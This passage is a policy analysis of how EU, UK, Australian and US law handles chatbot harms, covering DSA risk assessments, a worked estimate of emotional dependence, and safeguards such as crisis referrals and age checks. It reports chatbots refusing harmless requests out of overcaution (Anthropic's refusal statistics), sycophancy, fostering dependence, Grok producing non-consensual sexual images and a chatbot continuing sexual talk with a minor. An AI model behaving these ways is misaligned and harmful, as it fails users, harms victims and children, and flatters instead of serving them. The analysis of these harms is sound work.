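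However, the Act as Parliament passed it largely did not cover private chatbots that have no search function and don't let users share content with each other, much like the DSA. In February 2026, the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That alone would not require anyone to assess the risk of emotional dependence, because a chatbot can foster it without producing anything illegal.

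Australia relies on industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner registers and enforces. Codes registered in September 2025 cover AI companion chatbots, with duties from March 2026. They focus on children's exposure to material such as pornography and self-harm content, and the duties depend more on how risky a service is than on how many people use it. The codes therefore clearly cover a companion app that engages in sexual role-play with a thirteen-year-old, even if the app is small and never searches the web, but it is much less clear that they cover a chatbot that makes the same child dependent through innocent messages. The Commissioner can also question companies directly, and Slaughter and May mention a notice requiring Roblox to give information about grooming, sexual predators, cyberbullying and online hate.

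## How a systemic risk assessment of a chatbot works

Australia's codes name material that companies must keep away from children, whereas the DSA requires a designated provider to work out for itself what harm its service could do, how likely and serious that harm is, and what would reduce it. An independent auditor then checks the assessment, and the Commission can fine a provider that did it carelessly. OpenAI will go through this process for the first time by January 2027, and no provider has had to do it for a stand-alone chatbot before. Social networks, marketplaces and search engines have been doing it since 2023, so there are already reports and a few decisions to learn from.

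### Identifying and rating the risks

For a chatbot, the duty to assess critical new functionalities before launch may matter more than the yearly assessment, because a new model can suddenly change how the chatbot behaves. Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU initiative, summarises tests with prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs, in which 9% of GPT-4's replies invited a follow-up, compared with 99% of GPT-5's. Many such invitations are harmless offers of more detail, but a provider worried about overuse would want to know the rate before release. A change this large probably counts as a new functionality, even if the provider argues that it doesn't because the text box is the same, since the rule is meant to catch new risks before users meet them.

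X (2025) describes a common procedure in its report for the year to June 2025. Staff first rate the inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards. They then list the controls, such as moderation or default settings, and rate the residual risk, which is the risk left with those controls in place. X did this for 13 topics and concluded that its controls reduced the risk to low or medium for most of them.

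Although the factors in Article 34(2) lean towards feeds, each has a counterpart in a chatbot.

| Factor in Article 34(2) | What an assessor could examine in a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Recommender and other algorithmic systems | Whether training rewards agreement or warmth |
| Content moderation | Whether classifiers notice signs of crisis spread over many messages |
| Terms and conditions, and their enforcement | Whether anyone checks the minimum age |
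| Advertising systems | Whether advertising gives the provider a reason to prolong conversations |
| Data practices | What the chatbot's memory stores about a user's beliefs and moods |

The advertising row is relevant to ChatGPT because, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note, OpenAI announced adverts in the service across Europe a few weeks before the designation. Providers must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as a custom GPT built to spread myths about vaccines. They must consider differences between regions and languages too, since a safeguard that works in English may work less well in Estonian.

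The DSA prescribes no rating scale, so the best guide to the expected standard is the first fine for a poor assessment. In *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission criticises the online marketplace for relying on general information about its sector instead of evidence about its own service. Temu also seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products, and did not properly assess how its recommender system and influencer programme could spread them. The Commission's evidence included a mystery shopping exercise in which a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to test it with simulated users and compare the results with the provider's own rating.

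A more recent case is closer to the harms of chatbots. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole effect", in which a feed keeps recommending similar videos. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission is worried about harmful sequences of videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. The harm can build up even if each video, or each reply from a sycophantic chatbot, looks innocuous.

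TikTok had identified this danger in its own 2025 assessment. In a passage that the European Board for Digital Services quotes, TikTok warned that concentrated content "may be fine when viewed occasionally" but could be a problem for younger users who see it repeatedly. The Commission nevertheless found, preliminarily, that TikTok failed to assess the risk adequately. TikTok may still rebut the finding, but if it stands, a chatbot provider will need to do much more than state that some users might become emotionally dependent.

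### Mitigation and the guidelines on minors

Article 35 requires measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Its examples include changing the design of the service, testing and adapting algorithms, labelling deepfakes and providing parental controls. Providers must also consider how these measures affect fundamental rights, especially freedom of expression. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would avoid some dangerous replies, but it would also turn away a father who wanted to talk about losing his son to suicide.

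Providers have no official list of effective measures to copy. By law, the Board is supposed to identify best practices each year, but in both of its reports so far it has declined to call any measure even "good". It warns that companies may widely adopt a measure because it is cheap, and that providers reporting a measure, such as screen-time tools, doesn't prove that it works.

Assessors have more guidance on risks to minors, because the Commission adopted guidelines on protecting them in July 2025 under Article 28 of the DSA. The guidelines recommend making accounts private by default, turning off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay and "streaks", and adding safeguards around chatbots built into platforms. Under the guidelines, a user's own statement of age is not adequate age assurance. An assessor can check the product against each recommendation and record where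 it falls short. For instance, according to Better Internet for Kids, ChatGPT's rules required users to be at least 13 and to have parental consent if they were under 18, but testers found no real check of either, which would be a clear gap under the guidelines.

The Commission uses the guidelines as a benchmark for enforcing Article 28, which applies to online platforms. ChatGPT is designated as a search engine, so OpenAI could argue that the guidelines do not apply to it, except perhaps to custom GPTs. This argument would help OpenAI little, because Article 35 separately lists targeted measures for children among the safeguards for very large search engines, and the Board refers to the guidelines in its chapter on mitigation. The Commission would probably still consider the guidelines when judging whether OpenAI's measures were reasonable.

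Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most designated companies now measure themselves against the guidelines. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" them. Snapchat's list of risks now also includes access by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. Snapchat's change is more informative than Meta's statement because a reader can check next year what the company did about each risk.

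### Audits, publication and access to data

Under Article 37, the provider pays an independent organisation to audit its compliance every year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission, 2024) sets out the detailed rules. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each obligation, and a single negative one makes the overall opinion negative. Google complied with 94% of the obligations its auditor examined and still received a negative opinion for each service (Google, 2025). Google objects that this "binary standard" gives an inaccurate picture, and that a negative conclusion may concern only how a company documents its work. The objection is fair, so the conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 are more useful for assessing psychological harm than the overall opinion.

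Auditors sometimes reject the reasoning of the companies that pay them, at least on prominent issues. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub again refused to check the age of all visitors, arguing that checks would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But Pornhub had kept its policy after the first such rating, which suggests that audits need the Commission's backing.

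A provider sends its assessment to the regulators when it is complete, but under Article 42 it can wait until three months after receiving the audit to publish a version without confidential information. If OpenAI's first audit takes a full year from January 2027, the public may not see its first assessment until about April 2028, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the models it describes by then. Companies can publish sooner, as Google did with its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025).

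Asking the Commission for a copy has not been a good alternative. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission should analyse risk assessment report of social media firm X* (2025), a complaint was made in September 2024 that the Commission would not analyse whether it could release X's 2023 risk assessment report. The Ombudsman found maladministration more than a year later.

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Under Article 40(12), they can collect data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface. This helps in studying posts but is much less useful for chatbots, whose conversations are private. Article 40(4) is more promising because it allows researchers vetted by a national regulator to request internal data for studying systemic risks or checking whether safeguards are adequate. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using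 this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. A vetted researcher could ask OpenAI how many distinct users show signs of emotional attachment over three months, broken down by age, without reading anybody's conversations.

### What the 2026 filings say about generative AI

In 2025, most designated companies described AI as an emerging threat. In their 2026 reports, according to Scott and Jahangir, they consider generative AI when assessing risks of all kinds. Google added risks from people using AI when thinking about suicide and self-harm, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots, even though its Gemini chatbot is not itself designated. OpenAI will have to consider similar harms. After Google's report, a competitor could hardly call them unforeseeable.

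Outsiders may still rate the same product very differently. In its 2025 assessment of minors' rights on its search engine, Google rated access to services and unsuitable content by children below the minimum age as the highest inherent risk. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* concludes that Google's AI answers are "not safe enough to be kids' default answer machine", partly because Google leaves children to judge the sources. An age limit does not improve the answers for children old enough to use the service.

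The numbers in the filings can also be hard to interpret. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether this figure covered all the synthetic content on TikTok or only what the company had found.

X acknowledged in its 2026 report that AI features can lower the cost of producing "synthetic intimate imagery", but it treated this mostly as a risk from content that people make elsewhere and then post on X. Some of the material does come from elsewhere, since nudification websites are easy to find, but the emphasis is strange given that X's own chatbot had posted millions of images in nine days at the start of the year.

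### X's reports and the omission of Grok

Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports neither mentioned nor assessed Grok, presumably referring to the *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023), its 2024 successor and the report of August 2025. The omission is not a serious failing in the first report, which dates from September 2023, about two months before xAI launched Grok. It is much harder to excuse in the 2025 report, since many users had had access to Grok for more than a year by then. Consistent with Vergnolle's finding, that report names posts, Community Notes, Spaces, Communities, X Live and X Premium as examples of X's features, but not Grok. The 2026 report corrects the omission only in part, because it discusses AI features but places most of the risk outside X.

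X's 2025 report covers the year to June 2025, before the photo editing that caused the scandal. The duty to assess critical new functionalities before launch exists for this situation, and X writes that it does this. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* shows that regulators are examining whether X assessed Grok and sent them the assessment in time. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* argues that the legal question is whether the risk was foreseeable, not whether X intended every harmful image, and that non-consensual pornography was a well-known risk of image generators.

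X could justify leaving Grok out of its risk assessment only if Grok were a separate service. Vergnolle finds that xAI offers Grok in three variants and concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it either way. CREATe reaches a similar conclusion about built-in chatbots in general, because the DSA does not define "related system" and uses broad wording.

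Vergnolle also criticises X for classing the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" in one report, although X described the area as "highly adversarial". A low residual rating can be reasonable, since it is supposed to take account of controls, but one of X's controls, hash matching, would have missed the new images that Grok made. If X had included Grok in its assessment, it would have had to consider whether its main controls worked on new images, and the low rating would have been hard to justify.

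### A worked example: emotional dependence

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has 100 million monthly users in the EU, and its provider must assess the risk that users become emotionally dependent on it. For adults, the assessment counts only serious harm, so the provider has to distinguish dependence from ordinary fondness. Each kind of evidence informs a different part of the assessment.

| What the provider needs to know | Evidence | Result for 100 million users | What is missing |
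|---|---|---|---|
| How many people use it for company or support each week | Survey by Kirk and colleagues (8%) | 8 million | Whether its users resemble the survey's participants |
| How many show possible signs of strong attachment in a week | OpenAI's traffic count (0.15%) | 150,000 | The detector's error rates |
| How many of those are dependent | Review of a sample by clinicians | Unknown | The review itself |
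| How much of this a cooler model would prevent | Trial by Kirk and colleagues | About 16% of cases | Whether the trial's mild profile predicts real dependence |
| What the model does to encourage attachment | Simulated-user tests | A rate per reply | How often real users meet the behaviour |
| How bad the consequences can be | Chat logs, users' reports and lawsuits | Isolation, lost relationships | How common these outcomes are |

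In the trial, about 25% of people who used a relationship-seeking model fit the "dependency" profile, compared with 21% of those who used a relationship-avoiding one. The 16% is the relative difference, (25 − 21) / 25.

The provider can then estimate the number of avoidable cases over four weeks:

avoidable cases = users × share showing signs × share truly dependent × share due to design

If everyone uses the chatbot weekly, between 0.15% and 0.60% of users show signs of dependence over four weeks, depending on how many of the same people show signs in more than one week. The share of these people who are truly dependent is a guess, but 10% to 50% seems a reasonable range.

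Low: 100,000,000 × 0.15% × 10% × 16% = 2,400

High: 100,000,000 × 0.60% × 50% × 16% = 48,000

The high estimate is twenty times the low one. Most of that gap comes from guessing who is dependent and from not knowing whether the same people reappear each week. The calculation also applies OpenAI's rate to another company's product. A real provider that did this would repeat Temu's mistake of relying on general information about its sector.

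Two reasonable assessors could now disagree. Suppose the provider scores probability and severity from 1 to 4 each, multiplies the scores, and calls a product of up to 4 low, 6 or 8 medium, and 9 or more high.

| | Sceptical assessor | Precautionary assessor |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | 2,400 avoidable cases | 300,000 dependent users |
| Probability | 2 | 3 |
| Severity | 2 | 4 |
| Inherent risk | 4 (low) | 12 (high) |
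| Effect of controls | Lowers probability to 1 | No credit without evidence |
| Residual risk | 2 (low) | 12 (high) |

The sceptical assessor counts only cases that a different design would prevent and uses the low estimate, about one user in 42,000. This assessor scores severity at 2 because warmth made no measurable difference to average emotional health in the trial. The precautionary assessor counts everyone who may be dependent, or one user in 333, because Article 34 covers harm from the use of a service as well as from its design. This assessor scores severity at 4 because of reports of people who became isolated or lost relationships, though many of those reports also involved delusions. Both assessors calculated correctly and took the law into account.

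They also treat the controls differently. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* describes one such control, a referral to a support hotline when a conversation suggests a crisis. Somebody who chats contentedly for six hours a day might never trigger it. A useful rule is

residual cases = inherent cases × (1 − reach × effect)

where reach is the share of affected people whom the control reaches and effect is the share of those whom it helps. A control that reaches 60% of dependent users and helps 20% of them removes 12% of the cases, which would not justify lowering the rating by a full step. If the provider has never measured the effect, the precautionary assessor enters zero.

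The scoring system can hide serious harm. A rare death scores 1 × 4 = 4, the same as a fairly unlikely and moderate problem, and both are rated "low". "Probability" is also ambiguous, because a harm with a one in 42,000 chance of occurring is unlikely for any particular user but practically certain to happen to someone in a service with 100 million users. An assessor would do better to report the number of people affected and the harm's irreversibility separately than to combine them in one score.

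There is less data on minors. If 5% of users were under 18 and showed signs at the same rate, there would be 7,500 such minors a week. But a provider that asks only for a birth year does not know whether the 5% is right, and none of the trials discussed earlier measured how susceptible teenagers are. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, compared with around half of adults, so a provider should not assume that it has few young users. The precautionary rating is easier to defend for minors because the law can apply even if they do not suffer serious consequences.

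The provider could settle much of this disagreement by counting distinct users, having clinicians review flagged accounts and running a randomised trial of a less relationship-seeking model. Some civil society groups told the Board that companies should publish the results of such experiments on risky features.

### Self-assessment and its critics

The main criticism of the system is that companies choose what to assess and then evaluate their own work. Arning's *Latest DSA Risk Assessment Reports Are 'Copy & Paste'* describes a comparison that found no relevant progress between the previous reports and those from November 2025. Eurochild complains in *Online platforms' risk assessment reports under the DSA fall short* that companies provide no data on how common the risks to children are or whether the safeguards work. In the worked example, the lack of data on these two points allowed one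 assessor to write 2 and the other 12.

Arning and Eurochild speak for campaign groups, but others have found problems too. Ofcom, the UK regulator, examined 104 assessments under the Online Safety Act, and its *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) reports notable issues in how companies carried them out and recorded them. KGI's *Measuring Risk 2* (2026) uses a more revealing method, comparing Snap's and YouTube's 2025 assessments with documents from US lawsuits. In one such case, a jury found in early 2026 that Meta and YouTube were negligent in the design of their platforms. The lawsuits against OpenAI could eventually allow the same comparison for ChatGPT.

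The best argument for self-assessment is that the provider has the conversations, can run experiments on its own users and knows what it plans to launch. A regulator doing the assessment would depend on the provider for nearly all of this information, and would usually learn of a new model only when the public did. A written assessment also gives the regulator something to hold the company to. The Commission fined Temu for the poor quality of its assessment without having to prove that a particular charger had injured someone. This is a considerable advantage with chatbots, because it is so hard to prove what caused one person's illness.

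Systemic risk assessment works only if someone checks the assessments soon enough to matter. The Temu case took 19 months from the opening of proceedings to the fine. BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) on X covers a period that ended on 30 June 2025, six months before people began using Grok to digitally undress strangers. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a study of the Board's first report, argues that the Board needs to examine companies' assessments critically and draw on the work of academics and civil society.

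On balance, it makes sense for companies to measure the risks of their own chatbots, because nobody else can do it as well, but there is much less reason to let them decide what to measure. Others can challenge a risk rating that is too low, but they have no rating to challenge if the company leaves the chatbot out of its assessment. Article 35(3) allows the Commission to issue guidelines on specific risks. The Commission could use them to set common measures for chatbots, such as the number of distinct users who show signs of dependence in a quarter. For ChatGPT, it could start by stating publicly whether the assessment must cover conversations without a web search, before OpenAI decides that for itself.

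## Which safeguards reduce the harm

The precautionary assessor in the worked example gave no credit for unmeasured controls, and a strict regulator could treat most chatbot safeguards the same way. Companies have published a fair amount about how chatbots reply, such as how often a new model responds well to a message about suicide, but much less about whether fewer users become dependent or hurt themselves. A better reply is worth having, but it may not reduce harm, because the user may ignore it or might have been fine with the worse one.

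### Training the model to answer differently

Companies can reward a model during training for replies that follow written guidelines on sensitive conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI published before-and-after figures for an update to GPT-5 that it made with advice from more than 170 clinicians.

| Kind of conversation | Replies that passed OpenAI's automated test | Undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Poor replies in real traffic (estimate) |
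|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% before, 92% after | 39% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% before, 91% after | 52% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% before, 97% after | 42% fewer | 80% fewer |

The clinicians' ratings are the most informative, although the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The automated test applies the same guidelines that OpenAI trained the model to follow, and a model can learn to satisfy a guideline without becoming more useful to someone who is ill. The clinicians also compared the update with GPT-4o, while the baseline in the other two columns is an earlier GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 improved between August and early October 2025, which at least supports the direction of the change.

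Progress on sycophancy is harder to judge. Anthropic reports that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1 when another Claude model played the user. After Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in that area, and Anthropic saw improvements in other areas too. But when Anthropic had the 4.5 models continue older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus changed course appropriately in only 10% of them, Sonnet in 16.5% and Haiku in 37%. Some of these conversations probably needed no correction, since Anthropic had not selected them for bad replies.

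Anthropic had trained Haiku, which led that test, to push back more, but found that this could feel excessive to users and toned it down in Opus. A provider that wants a chatbot to be both friendly and willing to disagree has to give up a little of one for the other.

Companies can also train a model not to claim feelings or consciousness. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 claimed to be sentient much less often than GPT-4o, although the two models differ in many other ways. It is not obvious which expressions of feeling to prohibit. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to someone who prefers AI to people, the chatbot encourages human friendships but also writes "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me". A strict ban on such phrases would make the reply colder and spoil a lot of harmless fiction.

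The best evidence of effects on people comes from two randomised experiments discussed earlier. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used cooler models became less attached than those who used warmer ones. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people found the rule more often when the chatbot did not choose examples to suit their guess. A provider can reasonably claim that this kind of training reduces attachment and may reduce false confidence. It can't yet claim that fewer people become ill, because average emotional health in the Kirk trial was the same with warmer and cooler models.

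### Detecting a crisis and involving someone else

Most large providers add a second system that checks for signs of crisis. Anthropic's classifier triggers a banner that connects users to helplines in more than 170 countries through a partner, ThroughLine. OpenAI also shows local helplines. Since September 2025, it has tested a system that switches sensitive messages to a more careful model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to "strong reactions" from users (quoted in Willison, 2025), some of whom had chosen GPT-4o for its manner and found that a different model was answering their sensitive messages.

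Warning signs may be spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can consult in a later chat. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe replies rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is unclear how many replies were still unsafe. If 50% of replies had been safe at the start, a 39% relative increase would bring that to about 70%.

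Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries, so the summaries do not seem to make replies much worse for everyone else. But the summaries sometimes contain errors (they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy), and a mistaken one could make ChatGPT treat a healthy person as a danger to themselves.

Testers from outside the companies have also seen good replies. In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment Claude* (2026), testers used accounts representing 13-to-17-year-olds, and Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject. (Claude is for adults only, which makes the test a check on what happens when the age limit fails.)

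A crisis referral helps only if the person contacts the service and the service helps them. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* tells users that studies consistently show crisis counselling reduces distress. But if only one in twenty people who saw the helpline banner made contact, it would do little even if every call helped. Repeating the advice may not be enough either, if OpenAI is right about how often ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to seek help.

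OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate one other adult to be alerted if the user may be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact must accept within a week. If an automated system detects such a risk, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send an alert. Parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's can receive similar alerts.

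OpenAI uses human review to catch false alarms, which are unavoidable when detecting something rare. An unnecessary banner is a small nuisance, but an unnecessary alert could frighten a friend and embarrass the user. The review also reduces the user's privacy, because strangers presumably read at least part of a very private conversation. The alert itself gives only the general reason for concern, without quotations or a transcript.

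The feature probably reaches few people. If 5% of users at risk enrolled, 80% of their contacts accepted and the system caught 90% of crises, it would reach

0.05 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 3.6%

of those at risk. OpenAI announced the feature on the day the rollout began, so it had no results to report. The people with nobody to nominate may also be the ones who rely on ChatGPT most.

Alerts to parents can be sent even if the teenager has no one to nominate, but they give the teenager less choice. Few of the young Americans who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell a trusted adult, so an alert could save the life of a teenager whose parents didn't know anything was wrong. It could also lead teenagers who are afraid of a parent to stop telling anyone, including the chatbot.

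Overcautious chatbots can also fail people by refusing to talk and offering only a phone number. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research, which suggests that outright refusal is rare. But a request for research is easier to recognise as harmless than a message from a grieving father. In longer simulated conversations, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic does not say how many of the failures were overcautious rather than too lax.

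### Break reminders and labels

A break reminder is a notice that appears after a set time, often with a statement that the chatbot is not human. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions, and many American states now require companion chatbots to issue reminders. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists the required intervals.

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
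| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | Not required | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |

Many regular users would never see a break reminder that appears after three hours, since the companion users surveyed in *Self-Expansion Through AI* averaged about 47 minutes a day. The reminder would reach the heaviest users, who are of most concern, but they can dismiss it and carry on. There does not seem to be a published trial of whether break reminders shorten sessions or improve well-being.

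*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the other half of the notice, the statement that the chatbot is AI, in a randomised experiment. In it, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and conceal that goal. People's attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 points with the label, and 6.3 points with the label and the instructions.

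The AI label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot, probably because they already knew it was an AI. In every group, 98% to 99% identified it correctly. A short political conversation is very different from a year with a Replika partner, but companion users generally know they are talking to software too.

For some users, a reminder that they are talking to a chatbot could make things worse. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so the reminder may strengthen the bond. It may also make an isolated person feel more alone, and in extreme cases they fear it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They base this on related research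 and did not test reminders, but their argument is a good reason not to show one during a crisis.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result suggests that a notice telling users the chatbot tends to agree with them, whether or not they are right, would be better than one repeating that it is AI. A similar warning helped the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' study, especially against heavy sycophancy, and it would be inexpensive to test on real users.

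### Age checks, teen accounts and parental controls

Age assurance does not make a chatbot safer by itself. It determines who gets the safer version, or who may use the service at all. There are several methods:

- **Self-declaration:** the user enters a birth date or ticks a box. This is how Claude.ai enforces its minimum age of 18 at sign-up.
- **Signals from the device:** the operating system passes an age bracket to the app, so the user doesn't have to prove their age to each company.
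- **Estimation:** software guesses the user's age from a face scan or from how they write. Anthropic already flags users who mention being under 18, and in late 2025 it was developing a classifier for subtler signs.
- **Proof:** the user shows an identity document, or uses a cryptographic method that confirms only whether they are a minor.

An age signal from the device protects privacy fairly well, but if the person who set up the phone entered a false age, every app receives it. Age-estimation software misclassifies both minors and adults. Suppose that 5% of a million users are minors and that the software correctly classifies 90% of each group. It would flag 45,000 minors, miss 5,000 and wrongly flag 95,000 adults. More than two-thirds of the people it flagged would be adults, who would then have to give up some privacy by showing identification or accept a teenager's settings.

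Once a service identifies a user as a minor, it can change how the chatbot responds. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes ChatGPT more cautious about graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. The setting does not let parents read their child's conversations. This is a sensible compromise for a sixteen-year-old, but some parents of younger children will want more oversight. Controls that depend on linked parent and child accounts also don't protect children whose parents never link the accounts.

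Knowing a user's age helps only if the chatbot acts on it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who told a chatbot during role-play that they were underage, but the chatbot continued to use sexual language. Testing how a chatbot behaves towards a known minor is therefore at least as useful to a regulator as testing the age check. Neither test would show whether teenagers' well-being improves.

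### Character.AI's ban for under-18s

Character.AI went furthest in restricting minors' use. It limited under-18s to two hours a day and moved to ban them from open-ended chats, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). The ban took effect on 25 November 2025.

A year later, no before-and-after study of the ban appears to have been published, so its effect on young people's sleep, mood or friendships is unknown. Its effect on access is also unclear. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that signing up with a false age was easy and that, anecdotally, young people still got in, but it refers to the ban as still to come, so this may predate Character.AI's enforcement.

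Some users objected to losing a source of support. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* reports that people wrote that many teenagers used such apps more for comfort and creativity than for sexual content. Several supported limits on sexual material but wanted alternatives and time to adjust. Their request is reasonable, and a company could announce a date and reduce access gradually with little effort.

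*Me and My Bot* (2026) reports that adults have reacted strongly to similar changes, including Replika's removal of erotic role-play after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. In *Technically Love* (2026), users complained that filters seemed to tighten from month to month and that they couldn't reach company representatives. Better communication would have eased some of that distress without weakening the safeguard.

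Knox and colleagues suggest giving AI companions a natural way to end the relationship. Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left, which was easier on their owners than watching them die. A companion that said a cheerful goodbye might cause less grief than one that disappeared without warning, but the paper does not test this, and a badly written farewell could be manipulative.

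Users may also move to a service with weaker safeguards. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found Character.AI users discussing other platforms and sharing migration tools, but does not establish how many left. If a ban leads a share m of the affected users to move to a service k times as harmful, and the rest stop using such services, the remaining harm is m × k times the original. For example, if 30% move to a service twice as harmful, 60% of the original harm would remain. With 30% moving, the ban would increase total harm only if the new service were more than about 3.3 times as harmful.

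This calculation leaves out the teenagers who lost the benefits they got from the chatbot. It still suggests that some users switching to alternatives is a weak argument against a safeguard, unless the alternatives are very bad or almost everybody leaves. The argument is stronger against minor restrictions that annoy many users and protect few.

### Limits on editing images of real people

For image tools, evidence about outputs is close to evidence about harm to people, because each sexualised image a tool refuses to make means one fewer violation. A provider can train the model to refuse, check each finished picture before showing it, or block all edits to photos of real people. Blocking edits is the most reliable method, since software cannot determine whether the person in a photo has consented. It is also the least selective, and would prevent harmless edits such as trying a new haircut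 on one's own picture.

Grok's output fell sharply after X introduced restrictions in January 2026, which provides a rough before-and-after test. There was no comparison group, but the fall was so large and sudden that a loss of public interest is unlikely to explain it. Limiting a tool to paying users is still a poor safeguard by itself, because it mainly reduces the number of images and leaves the worst ones available to any subscriber.

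The evidence also does not show how much abuse moved to Grok's own app and website or to nudification sites. The EU's ban is meant to close off some of these routes. Labelling fakes is no substitute for preventing them, because the images cause harm even when nobody believes they are real.

### What the law requires and what companies must report

| Law | Applies from | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
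| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Regular AI reminders; referral to crisis services |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Published crisis protocol; AI notice where users could be misled; break reminders for known minors |
| EU AI Act, transparency rules | 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI; labels on deepfakes |
| Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Crisis protocols; AI reminders; limits on engagement techniques |
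| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | 1 January 2027, most duties from 1 July | Age assurance; protective defaults for minors; risk assessments and audits |

Several of the newer US state chatbot laws, including Oregon's and Washington's, let individuals sue for damages, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's SB 243 also lets injured users sue, and they can claim at least $1,000 per violation (California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025)). In the EU, the AI Office enforces the disclosure rule for chatbots whose provider also makes the underlying model, such as ChatGPT (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

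The newer laws focus more on how chatbots behave. Washington restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, including imitating a romantic partner and asking for gifts to keep the relationship going (IAPP, *A view from DC*). California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, creates liability for failing to take reasonable measures against excessive flattery and emotional manipulation (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*). OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

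Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors, which include turning off long-term memory and push notifications by default. The law also replaces SB 243's three-hour break reminder for minors with broader duties, including time limits. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. On Eichen and Leong's more detailed reading, an operator can instead give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, which would matter to a child who is afraid of a parent.

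There is almost no compliance data yet. California's SB 243 requires operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, but only from July 2027. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes similar annual reports under those states' laws, which start in January. Anthropic has published a crisis protocol of the kind SB 243 requires, without referral figures. In Europe, more than 180 organisations have signed the code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, which commits them to comply but does not show whether they do.

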